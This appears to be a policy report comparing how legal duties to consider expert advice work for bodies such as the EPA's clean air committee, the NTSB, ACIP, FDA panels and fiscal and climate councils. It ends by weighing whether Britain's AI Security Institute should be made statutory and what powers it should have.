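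The committee has had less success with the ozone limit that protects plants. Ozone damage builds up over a growing season, so the committee wanted a limit on cumulative exposure over several months. The EPA agreed that this was the most biologically relevant measure, but set the plant limit equal to the health limit anyway. It justified this by comparing the health limit with a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, well above the committee's maximum of 15. The judges sent the plant limit back in 2013 for the same defect they had found in the visibility limit. The EPA again set the two limits equal in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit (2019) sent the plant limit back a second time. In December 2020 the EPA left it unchanged.

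### The clean air committee since 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA's acting head dismissed every member of the committee. President Biden's appointee had done the same in March 2021, arguing that the first Trump administration had politicised the selection of members. Both could do this because the EPA's head appoints the members and the act does not protect them from dismissal. It is unconfirmed whether a new committee has advised on any limit since.

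The EPA has also tried to undo a limit without making a new rule. In 2024 it lowered the annual limit for fine particles to 9 micrograms. In November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel that limit, agreeing with some objections from industry groups and Republican-led states. If the court cancels it, the earlier, higher limit will return without the EPA having to publish a proposal and explain how it differs from the committee's advice. The outcome is unconfirmed. British ministers similarly bypassed their drugs council when they controlled magic mushrooms through a bill.

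### National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft, rail and other transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. It is independent of the Department of Transportation, which regulates most of these industries, and it cannot make rules itself.

By law, the Transportation Secretary must reply in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The department must give a timetable for whatever it agrees to adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The public can read the replies. The law sets no deadline for carrying out a recommendation, and the Board can't penalise the department for missing its own timetable.

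The Board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports an uptake rate of a little over 80%. Its staff generally count a recommendation as successful if they judge that the recipient eventually carried it out or solved the problem in another acceptable way. They leave out recommendations that are still open and some that later events made irrelevant.

This way of counting makes the Board look more influential than a stricter measure would, because a recommendation that a regulator adopts after thirty years counts as much as one adopted in three months. The rate also covers airlines, manufacturers, states and other recipients that have no legal duty to reply, so it does not measure how the department itself responds. A separate current rate for the department is unconfirmed. The figure also cannot be compared with the 23% uptake rate of Britain's Climate Change Committee,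 which measures what ministers promised in written replies, not what they eventually did.

Three cases show what can happen after a reply:

- **Automatic train control:** After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, killing four people, the Board recommended equipment that would stop a train if the driver missed a signal. Regulators did not require it nationally for decades. In September 2008 a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and Congress passed a law the following month that ordered railways to install such equipment by the end of 2015. It later extended the deadline, and the railways finished in December 2020.
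- **Aircraft fuel tanks:** A fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. That December the Board recommended reducing the flammable vapour in tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the department that regulates flying, thought the available methods too expensive. Its engineers later developed a cheaper system, and the FAA made a rule in 2008.
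- **Seats for infants:** The Board has long recommended that children under two have their own seats and restraints on aircraft, not sit on an adult's lap. The FAA declined to require this in 2005. It argued that the cost of an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, and that more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air.

The infant seat case is the best example of a duty to respond working as intended, even though the regulator rejected the advice. The FAA gave a reason that anyone could check, so the Board and others could dispute its estimate of how many families would drive. In the train case, the government did not reject the idea outright, but the equipment was installed only after a disaster and intervention by Congress.

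### Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Energy Department runs the sites where the United States makes and maintains its nuclear weapons, and largely regulates its own nuclear safety there. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check that work. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them. The Board can inspect sites and demand information, but it can't order the department to do anything. Its act instead obliges the Energy Secretary to go through a series of steps:

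1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation and considers any comments before issuing the final version.
2. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. The department must publish the answer.
3. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board can revise or reaffirm it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and reports the reasons to Congress.
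4. After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary normally has 90 days to send the Board a plan for carrying it out.
5. The department should complete the plan within a year. If it can't, the Secretary must tell Congress why and give a new date.

The last two steps make this duty stronger than the transport duty. The Energy Secretary cannot just accept the advice and stop there, because acceptance creates a plan with dates that the Board and Congress can track.

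The Board has issued about 60 recommendations since 1990, roughly half of them in its first five years. Secretaries have accepted the great majority, at least in part, though the exact number of partial and complete rejections is unconfirmed. The clearest rejection came in 2019, when the Board recommended better protection for workers at a South Carolina site that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The Secretary refused, arguing that the department was already making improvements. The Board reaffirmed its advice, but the department did not change its position.

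The department has been much slower to carry out recommendations than to accept them. In 1994 the Board warned that plutonium and other materials left over from weapons production were deteriorating, and urged the department to make the most dangerous ones safe within two to three years. The Secretary accepted the recommendation, but much of the work was still unfinished in January 2000, so the Board issued a second one. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake could start a fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos and spread radioactive material beyond the site. The Secretary accepted that recommendation as well. Staff soon removed some of the flammable material, but work on strengthening the building and its safety systems continued for more than a decade.

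Nobody appears to have published an average delay, and the few well-known cases may be slower than most. Nuclear construction is also slow everywhere. Still, having to explain delays to Congress evidently did not make the department keep to a one-year timetable on large projects.

A department that must answer its adviser may try to limit what the adviser can learn. A 2018 Energy Department order narrowed the Board's access to some facilities and documents. Congress responded in December 2019 by amending the act to strengthen the Board's right of access. An institute that tests AI models with a developer's permission has no comparable right of access.

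Vacancies can stop the process. The Board normally needs three members to issue a recommendation, and by early 2025 it had only two. Whether it has since regained a quorum is unconfirmed. By not nominating members, a president can spare the Energy Secretary from having to answer the Board without amending the act.

### Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices

The advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has the most direct legal effect of the four. The committee recommends who should receive which vaccines. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, must consider the committee's advice but normally decides whether to adopt it. The Food and Drug Administration decides separately whether a company may sell a vaccine, and it can choose whether to consult its own committees.

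Under other laws, the committee's recommendations can determine who pays for a vaccine. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, most private health insurers must cover the vaccine without charging the patient. The government must also use the committee's list when it buys vaccines to provide free to children who are uninsured or otherwise eligible. That programme supplies about half of American children.

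The Health Secretary appoints the committee's members. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, removed all 17 and began choosing replacements. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). The new members voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns and for Covid-19 vaccination. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, without a committee vote.

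The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of the appointments, the new committee's votes and the January changes. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, meaning he found the groups likely to win but had not finally decided the case. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to have balanced membership, and Murphy concluded that Kennedy had probably broken that law, as the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) explains. He wrote that only six of the fifteen members at the time appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines".

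The government had argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that Kennedy could change the childhood schedule without it. This argument describes the committee's relationship with the CDC fairly well, but it leaves out the insurers and the federal purchasing programme.

Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the government appealed only the block on the 13 appointments, not the suspension of the votes or the January changes. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said that Murphy had not explained his legal authority or justification for blocking the appointments. Kennedy's appointees may therefore return even if he chose them improperly. No decision on the appeal is known.

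The lawsuit stopped a group of doubtful advisers from changing policy, but it could not replace them with better ones. The committee has not met since the ruling, so the laws that depend on its votes have had no new recommendations to apply. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays a Guardian report, describes a new Moderna flu vaccine that regulators approved in August for people aged 50 and over. If the committee does not recommend it by the end of 2026, insurers will not have to cover it until at least January 2029. In some states, pharmacists cannot give a vaccine without the committee's recommendation.

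Experts told the Guardian that Kennedy could have appointed new members through the proper procedure. The government's lawyer said in court that any new appointments might face another challenge. Demasi reports in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the health department invited nominations on 30 October, with a deadline of 31 December.

Kennedy had a good reason to want control of the committee's membership because its votes had legal effect. By replacing 17 people, he could change what insurers had to cover and what the government bought without asking Congress to amend either law. He said he replaced the old members because they had conflicts of interest, and he could have had both motives.

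But legal force can't be the only reason governments replace advisers. Presidents of both parties have removed every member of the clean air committee, whose advice the EPA can reject with an adequate explanation. In May 2025, Trump dismissed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, whose recommendations aren't binding. The vaccine case shows that a committee with legal force is worth controlling, but it doesn't follow that members of weaker committees are safe from dismissal.

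American constitutional law even encourages this control. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025, employers challenged their duty to provide insurance covering care that another expert panel recommends, such as some cancer screening. They argued that the panel's members had so much power that the president had to nominate them and the Senate had to confirm them. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Health Secretary could dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. British ministers also kept control over binding vaccine advice, but they did so by choosing the questions.

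## Do mandatory duties change decisions more than discretionary ones?

British and American governments often followed advice that the law required them to consider, but they might have followed it anyway. For example, British ministers accepted every main wage rate that the Low Pay Commission recommended. They had to explain any refusal to Parliament, but they might have accepted the same rates without that duty.

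A fair test would compare similar advice given to similar decision-makers, only some of whom had a duty to consider it. Ideally, legislators would choose at random which advisers the duty covered, but no government is likely to agree to that. The next best option is to study one adviser before and after its legal position changes, while its staff, remit and government stay the same. Researchers would have to track each piece of advice for the same length of time, recording what the government promised, what it did and how long it took. They would also need to know what the adviser considered recommending but left out.

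Comparing acceptance rates between bodies can give a misleading picture of what a duty does. The US drug regulator agreed with 88% of its advisers' votes, which it was free to overrule, while British ministers accepted only 23% of the climate recommendations they answered under a legal duty. The gap probably comes from the kind of advice given, since a drug panel usually votes yes or no on one product, whereas many of the climate recommendations called for ministers to spend money or change another department's plans.

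### The drug regulator's advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can ask panels of outside experts for advice, and they usually vote at a public meeting. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but American law requires officials to review a panel's recommendations and document the reasons for their final decision. Considering the advice is therefore not strictly discretionary, though it is close enough to serve as a baseline.

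Three studies have measured how often the FDA agreed with its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered all of the FDA's committees from 2008 to 2015. It found 376 meetings with a vote, and the agency's final action matched the advice 78% of the time. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only the drug committees, which held 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. It could compare 298 votes with what the agency did, and the agency had followed 262 of them (88%) by November 2022. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement within a year across 88 meetings.

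Daval and colleagues also separated favourable from unfavourable votes on new drugs. The later column leaves out eight votes, each replaced by a second vote on the same drug.

| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on the cut-off date. After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them (73%) the agency had not approved a drug that the panel supported. Zhang and colleagues similarly reported that the FDA was more restrictive than the panel in 75% of disagreements. But by November 2022, in 20 of the 25 remaining disagreements, the agency had approved a drug after an unfavourable vote.

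Many of those approvals came years later, when companies may have had better trial results, so the FDA had not necessarily overruled the panel. Among drugs that won approval, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The agency rarely called a panel back to look at the new evidence. In all eight cases where a panel voted again on the same drug, the second vote was favourable and the FDA approved the drug.

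The results for safety measures, such as new warnings on a label, differ even more. Zhang told the trade publication RAPS that the FDA had not followed 13 of 27 votes on safety, and that in 12 of those cases it had taken no safety step within a year (RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*). Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and covered only drugs, found that the agency had followed 23 of 26. The difference could arise because the FDA acts slowly on warnings. Advice from an AI safety institute that tests a model ten days before release would be worth very little if it were followed that slowly.

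Even a correct agreement rate would not measure influence. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate: the panels persuade the FDA, they predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges the meetings to favour the answer it wants. Only the first is influence, and the published votes don't show whether it explains the agreement.

The FDA also largely chooses when to consult its advisory committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed beforehand fell from 59% to 6% over about a decade (Craven 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). Yet the FDA's rate of agreement with its committees stayed fairly steady. An agency can therefore rely much less on outside advice without its agreement rate changing, because the rate covers only the questions it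 asked.

### How an uptake rate can rise when nothing changes

Uptake rates are a misleading measure of a duty's effect. Governments that already intend to listen are the most willing to accept a duty, so a high rate after it takes effect may reflect their attitude more than the law. Advisers may soften recommendations that they expect ministers to refuse, or add ones that ministers already planned to carry out. Ministers may also accept a recommendation and never act on it.

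Softening its advice can raise an institute's uptake rate even if ministers' decisions don't change. Suppose an AI safety institute makes 150 recommendations in a year and ministers accept 117 of them, or 78%. Parliament then requires ministers to answer every recommendation in public. The institute's staff worry that a published refusal will be hard to reverse, so when the same 150 problems come up the following year, they drop the 20 recommendations they consider hopeless and send the other 130. Ministers accept the same 117 as before, and the uptake rate is now 90%.

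No decision has changed, and the public knows less than before because the 20 hardest recommendations no longer appear anywhere. A minister could still accurately tell Parliament that the government now accepts nine-tenths of the institute's advice.

Adding easy recommendations is a much less efficient way to get the same result. If the institute kept all 150 recommendations, it would have to add 180 that ministers were certain to accept to reach a 90% acceptance rate. Researchers could probably spot that, since the institute's output would more than double, but the disappearance of 20 recommendations is easier to miss.

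Checking what ministers carried out only partly solves the problem. If they carried out 70 of the 117 accepted recommendations in both years, the share of all recommendations carried out would rise from 47% to 54%, again with no change in what they did. Researchers would have to compare the number and importance of the actions, and check the institute's internal test findings for problems that led to no recommendation.

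An effective duty could also lower the uptake rate. Suppose the staff became bolder because ministers now had to answer them, and added 50 difficult recommendations to the original 150. If ministers accepted 10 of the new ones as well as the original 117, the uptake rate would fall from 78% to 64% (127 of 200), although the institute had changed ten decisions.

### Fiscal councils

Economists have come closer to a fair test with fiscal councils, independent bodies that check a government's budget forecasts and its compliance with borrowing or spending limits. Many European governments created one after the 2008 financial crisis, often because EU law required it. Newer councils more often than older ones have a right to have the government either follow their advice or explain why it hasn't.

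*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compared each of 27 EU countries with itself over time, with and without a fiscal council. This method removes the effects of shocks that hit every country in the same year and of lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of careful budgeting.

Countries with a council made more accurate forecasts of their budget balance before interest payments. In the main estimate, the typical error was smaller by about one percentage point of GDP, a reduction equal to roughly two-thirds of the average error. Deficits and spending were also about one percentage point of GDP better relative to their legal limits. Both results were only weakly significant, meaning chance would produce results as large up to one time in ten if councils made no difference. The researchers found no clear effect on forecasts of economic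 growth or compliance with debt limits.

The apparent effect on compliance was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for errors in the budget forecasts. They infer that councils work largely by making budget plans more realistic. This could happen without a duty to respond, because officials have a reason to forecast more carefully when they know an expert will check their forecasts.

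The study tests whether having a council helps, but doesn't isolate the effect of a duty to answer it. The researchers also tested particular features in place of a council's mere presence, including legal independence and a protected budget, but could not identify which ones mattered. They wrote that the actual influence of comply-or-explain obligations "remains unclear" and that experience with them had been mixed. They also warned that causality was difficult to establish and that governments might respond to a council with more sophisticated accounting tricks.

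Other studies have similar findings and similar limits. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014) assembled the first international dataset, covering 29 councils, and linked well-designed ones to stronger public finances. But Beetsma and colleagues note that the causation could run the other way, since countries with sound finances may be more willing to set up a good council. *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits* (Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean) found that EU countries with councils had smaller deficits between 2000 and 2019. That paper was published by Romania's fiscal council, which had an interest in the result.

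It is hard to separate the effect of a mandatory duty from the motives of the government that adopted it. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* suggests that a fiscal council's design can indicate whether politicians wanted a genuine check or a smokescreen. If so, a strong duty to respond may show that the government was already willing to listen. Austria's government voluntarily commits to answering its fiscal council regularly and publishes the answers, according to country tables from the Council of the European Union. Making this practice law might not change how often Austria follows the council's advice, but the same law might matter a great deal to a government that ignored its council.

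Fiscal rules and councils are common, but governments still often break the rules. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), based on a survey of 123 countries and 54 councils, reports that about 60% of advanced economies broke their debt rules between 2014 and 2019, and about 20% broke their deficit limits. These figures don't prove that councils fail, because many countries with rules have no council to monitor them, and compliance might have been worse without the councils that exist.

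The same survey offers some evidence that specifying an action in advance has more effect than a general promise. The full working paper, *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso et al., 2025), describes research on laws that set out what a government must do once its debt passes a threshold. The researchers compared each country that adopted such a law with a composite of similar countries. After a year, the extra interest lenders demanded had fallen by more than a quarter. This design is stronger than most, but the study measured lenders' expectations rather than governments' actions. The trigger was also a number in the public accounts, which leaves less room for argument than an expert's warning.

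### National climate councils

The duty itself varies more among climate councils. Averchenkova's *National climate advisory bodies* (2026) compares nine councils and reports that Germany's has had limited influence because the government need not respond to it. She contrasts it with the councils in Ireland and New Zealand, whose climate laws do require a response. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Climate Policy Councils Success Factors and Lessons Learned* (2021) likewise concludes that a legal obligation to respond strongly affects the advice's impact.

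The conclusion is plausible, but these councils differ in much more than the duty, as some of Averchenkova's own figures show:

| Country | Government's duty to respond | Approximate staff | Advises on national targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | 3 | No |
| Ireland | Reasons for departing from a recommended carbon budget; otherwise indirect, through a parliamentary committee | 12 | Yes |
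| New Zealand | Yes, though the government has proposed weakening it | 80 | Yes |
| Denmark | Yes, plus a duty to propose new measures if policies fall short | 28 | Yes |

Germany's council has three staff and mostly checks the assumptions behind the government's plans. New Zealand's has had about 80 and recommends the emissions budgets. The New Zealand council's advice would probably carry more weight even if neither government had to respond. Greenpeace International commissioned Averchenkova's paper for proceedings that followed a court ruling against Switzerland on climate policy. The paper's purpose was to recommend a strong council, though that doesn't make her comparison wrong.

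A larger sample would help only if researchers could classify the councils consistently. *Climate governance systems in Europe* (Evans and Duwe, 2021) surveyed national advisory bodies for the European Environment Agency. According to the agency's summary, almost every European country has at least one such body, and their roles depend heavily on the national system. Ariadne, a German research project on energy policy, says that existing definitions of climate institutions don't allow systematic comparison across countries.

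Studying one council before and after a change in the law would avoid many of these difficulties. No such study of climate or fiscal councils has been found, though one could be done in two countries.

Denmark's Climate Act of 2020 introduced what Averchenkova calls a duty to act. The climate council assesses whether the government's policies will probably meet the national targets. The minister makes a separate assessment and must present new measures if the targets are not likely to be met. Parliament then examines both assessments and can demand more. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reports that observers thought the council had little influence before the Act, and links this to the Danish practice of settling climate policy through agreements between parties. A researcher could compare how governments treated the council's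 advice before and after 2020. But Denmark also adopted a more ambitious emissions target at the same time, so any improvement might reflect stronger political support for climate policy.

New Zealand could provide the opposite test, in which a duty is weakened. In late 2025 its government announced plans to reduce the commission's role in advising on emissions plans and to delay by two years its own obligations to respond. The amendment was still pending in August 2026. If it passes, researchers could check whether ministers accept fewer recommendations or just explain themselves later. They would have to consider that a government that weakens a duty may already have become less interested in the advice.

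### Four effects that a duty might have

A duty to consider advice could change the decision, the time it takes, the public record or how politically damaging it is to refuse the advice. It might change one of these without the others, and the evidence for these effects is uneven. In the table, "strong" means the effect is directly visible in several bodies, "moderate" means it is visible but incomplete, and "weak" means the evidence has serious rival explanations.

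| Possible effect | Evidence | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller public record | Strong | British ministers answered most climate recommendations in writing, and the US transport department's replies to accident investigators are public |
| A faster reply | Moderate | Statutory deadlines give officials a date to meet, but nobody has compared reply times with and without one |
| Faster action | Weak | English vaccination programmes took over a year to start even under a binding duty, and some American safety measures took decades |
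| A higher political cost of refusal | Weak | Critics quote advice against ministers, but they can do so whenever the advice is public |
| A different decision | Weak | Studies link fiscal and climate councils to better policy, but do not separate the duty from the council's staff, remit and government |

Scholars could calculate an uptake rate for Britain's climate committee because ministers had to answer its reports. Refusals are hard to count where ministers are allowed to ignore advice without responding. Published uptake rates therefore tend to come from bodies whose advice governments must answer or which, like the FDA's panels, vote in public. The evidence probably leaves out the advisers whom governments ignore most.

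When a government body rejects advice, publicity may also cause much of the political damage that people attribute to a duty to consider it. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory panel had voted against it almost unanimously. The vote did not bind the agency, but the controversy damaged its reputation because the meeting and the vote were public. British ministers suffered little political damage when they explained why they had set a higher apprentice wage than the Low Pay Commission advised. Rejecting advice seems to be politically damaging when the public can see the advice and is inclined to agree with it.

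The best evidence that duties affect decisions comes from those a court can enforce. Court rulings on the American ozone limit meant to protect plants and on Britain's climate plans changed what each government had to do next. But the ozone limit stayed the same, and the British rulings did not rest on the duty to answer the climate committee.

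## Should the institute be created by statute, and with what powers?

A duty to consider an institute's advice would be worth little if ministers could close the institute whenever they disliked its advice. People who want a statute usually start from that risk, but they disagree about what else the statute should do. Some want it only to protect the institute, while others also want it to create legal powers over developers, often to be held by a different body.

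### The case for a statute

Lord Tarassenko argued in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that AISI needed protection from a change of government, because a future government with President Trump's views on AI could repurpose or close it "overnight" (Hansard). Anthropic had recently let AISI test its Mythos Preview model, which no other government body outside the United States had received. Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test AI systems before and after release and advise both government and Parliament, but the bill did not win a place in the ballot that allots debating time to such bills.

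American supporters have mostly asked for a permanent institute without the power to compel companies. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, urged Congress to authorise the US institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Companies would still submit their models voluntarily, as they do with facial recognition software, which NIST tests and ranks by accuracy. The bills in Congress take the same approach.

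A statute could also stop ministers from narrowing the institute's mandate on their own. When ministers dropped bias from AISI's work in 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also supports statutory powers over developers. In *Safety first?*, written shortly before the 2024 Seoul summit, it called for such powers to replace voluntary testing. By July 2026 it wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the reason is that AISI has excellent technical staff but its testing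 is disconnected from any regulatory action.

Two parliamentary committees have since reached similar conclusions. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single statutory oversight body that could impose sanctions (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right of access to models.

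The record of voluntary access partly supports them. In 2024 MPs were already worried by reports that AISI could not test some models before release, despite promises at the Bletchley Park summit (Computer Weekly). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company. He would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*). A month later AISI published a letter saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express). Access to new models had resumed by October.

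A statutory right to publish would also protect an institute from an instruction like the one that reportedly halted CAISI's public reports in June 2026, but only if ministers could not dismiss its head for using that right.

### Australia's two climate bodies

Australia is an unusually good test of whether a statute makes a body last, because a new government tried to close two climate bodies at once and only one of them was created by statute.

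| | Climate Commission | Climate Change Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A government decision of February 2011 | The Climate Change Authority Act 2011 |
| Job | Explaining climate science to the public | Advising on emissions targets and climate policy |
| Members | A small group of commissioners led by the scientist Tim Flannery | A chair, the country's chief scientist and up to seven others |
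| What the new government did in 2013 | Closed it on 19 September | Introduced a bill to abolish it in November |
| Result | The commissioners continued as a charity | The authority survived with far fewer staff |

Tony Abbott's conservative coalition took office on 18 September 2013 and closed the Climate Commission the next day, without needing a vote in Parliament. The government expected to save about A$1.6 million a year from the closure.

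Abbott also wanted to abolish the Climate Change Authority, but he needed the Senate's approval, and it rejected his bill in March 2014. A new Senate sat from July, and a small party whose votes the government needed decided to keep the authority.

The authority continued the work its act required while the government was trying to abolish it. In February 2014 it published a review in which it judged Australia's 2020 target, a 5% cut in emissions from 2000 levels, to be inadequate. It recommended a 15% cut, plus a further 4% from credits Australia had built up by beating an earlier target. The government kept the 5% target. The act had therefore protected the authority's existence, functions and ability to publish unwelcome advice, but not its influence over the target.

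It also did not protect the authority's funding or membership. Staff numbers fell from about thirty to about ten. The exact budget for each year is unconfirmed. The chair, former central bank governor Bernie Fraser, resigned in September 2015, and the government soon filled vacancies with its own choices, including two former conservative politicians. Two of the remaining members, Clive Hamilton and John Quiggin, resigned in early 2017. Quiggin complained that ministers had missed a legal deadline for responding to one of the authority's reports.

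After Labor returned to power in 2022, it promised the weakened authority A$42.6 million over four years and gave it a role in advising on new targets. Because the authority still existed and had kept its legal functions, ministers could rebuild it instead of founding a new one.

The comparison is limited because the two bodies did different jobs, and a government can more easily do without a public information campaign than without advice on its targets. The authority also survived because its opponents lacked a majority in the Senate. In Britain, a government with a Commons majority could repeal an act much more easily, since the Lords can delay most bills by only about a year. Repeal is harder in the United States, where it needs both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature.

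Closing an AI safety institute could also do more lasting damage than closing Australia's Climate Commission did. Flannery and his colleagues relaunched their work as the Climate Council, which raised roughly A$1 million from the public in its first weeks. Climate scientists can do much of their work with published data. AISI's engineers could set up a charity too, but they would lose access to classified intelligence and perhaps to unreleased models.

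### The case against

Some supporters of a statute worry that it would age badly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper with academics, warned that a rushed bill could soon be out of date. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, told peers in June 2026 that he feared a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with people still discussing the legislation seven years later.

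Technical rules do have this problem. The paper compared three ways of deciding which models deserve scrutiny: the EU's threshold for training computation, an American threshold ten times higher, and a proposed Californian threshold of $100 million in training costs. All three are imperfect measures of danger, and a small model trained for a harmful purpose could fall below any of them. But an act that establishes an institute does not need to contain a threshold. The Climate Change Act has lasted since 2008 partly because ministers set each carbon budget separately. However, leaving details to ministers gives them back some of the control the statute was meant to limit.

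A second concern is recruitment. The peers who opposed a new regulator in June did not rely on it, but it follows from how AISI works. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, says that many of the institute's more than 100 technical staff took pay cuts. Engineers who joined a small, fast team close to the Prime Minister might not want to spend two years helping set up a new public body.

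Whether a statute would slow recruitment depends on its terms. Ministers usually control pay at arm's-length bodies too, so legal separation alone would not let the institute pay more. An act could allow higher pay, and some candidates might prefer an employer that the next government could not quickly close. CAISI, which has no statute, had three heads between April and July 2026, so remaining an administrative body does not guarantee stability either.

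Developers might also share less with a body that could compel them. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to be statutory but not a regulator mainly for this reason, arguing that enforcement would undermine AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Contributors to the Institute's paper included people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. They did not necessarily endorse every point, but their companies clearly had an interest in whether AISI would have enforcement powers.

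AISI depends on this trust for some of its best work. Xander Davies, who leads its team for attacking models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to the same article, which The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A court order could make a company hand over a model, but it could hardly make the company's engineers volunteer their concerns about it.

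But the argument conflates the power to compel evidence with the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Manufacturers still lend their engineers to its investigations. Companies seem to cooperate with investigators who can compel evidence, at least when those investigators do not also decide the punishment. An AI safety institute could likewise have a right of access without the power to punish.

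The final objection is that distance from ministers reduces the institute's influence. Transformer's comparison of AISI and CAISI supports this, because AISI's standing appeared to come largely from its closeness to the Prime Minister. The Tony Blair Institute draws the opposite lesson from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body that never gained its promised independence and, in the Tony Blair Institute's view, became less effective as a result.

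Being close to the Prime Minister helps an institute when the Prime Minister is interested, as Burnham was in November 2026. It helps much less when the Prime Minister isn't, which is when independence would be most useful. The Climate Change Committee shows that an adviser at arm's length can still get its main recommendations adopted, but it usually has months to make its case, while an institute warning about an AI model may have to persuade a minister within days.

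### Three designs

AISI is currently an adviser inside a ministry. Tarassenko and the Tony Blair Institute would turn it into an arm's-length statutory adviser. The campaign group ControlAI would go further and make it a regulator that licenses the developers of the most advanced models.

| | Adviser inside a ministry | Arm's-length statutory adviser | Regulator with testing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
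| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement, unless the act adds a right of access | By legal order, where the developer is within reach |
| Access to state secrets | Easiest, as staff already work inside government | Possible with cleared staff and a legal route for sharing | Possible, but harder to protect if a developer goes to court |
| Independence | As much as the minister allows | As much as the act secures over appointments, money and publication | The same, but it also takes its own decisions |
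| Speed | Days | Days for a test, though the body takes much longer to set up | Slower, because developers need notice, a hearing and an appeal |
| Risk of capture by industry | High, as it needs developers' goodwill | High without a right of access, lower with one | Less need for goodwill, but more reason for developers to lobby it |
| Who answers to the legislature | The minister | The institute's head for its advice, the minister for the response | The regulator's head for its decisions, the minister for the law |

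Speed is the best argument for leaving AISI where it is. The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A regulator could test just as quickly, but it would need longer to act lawfully on the results.

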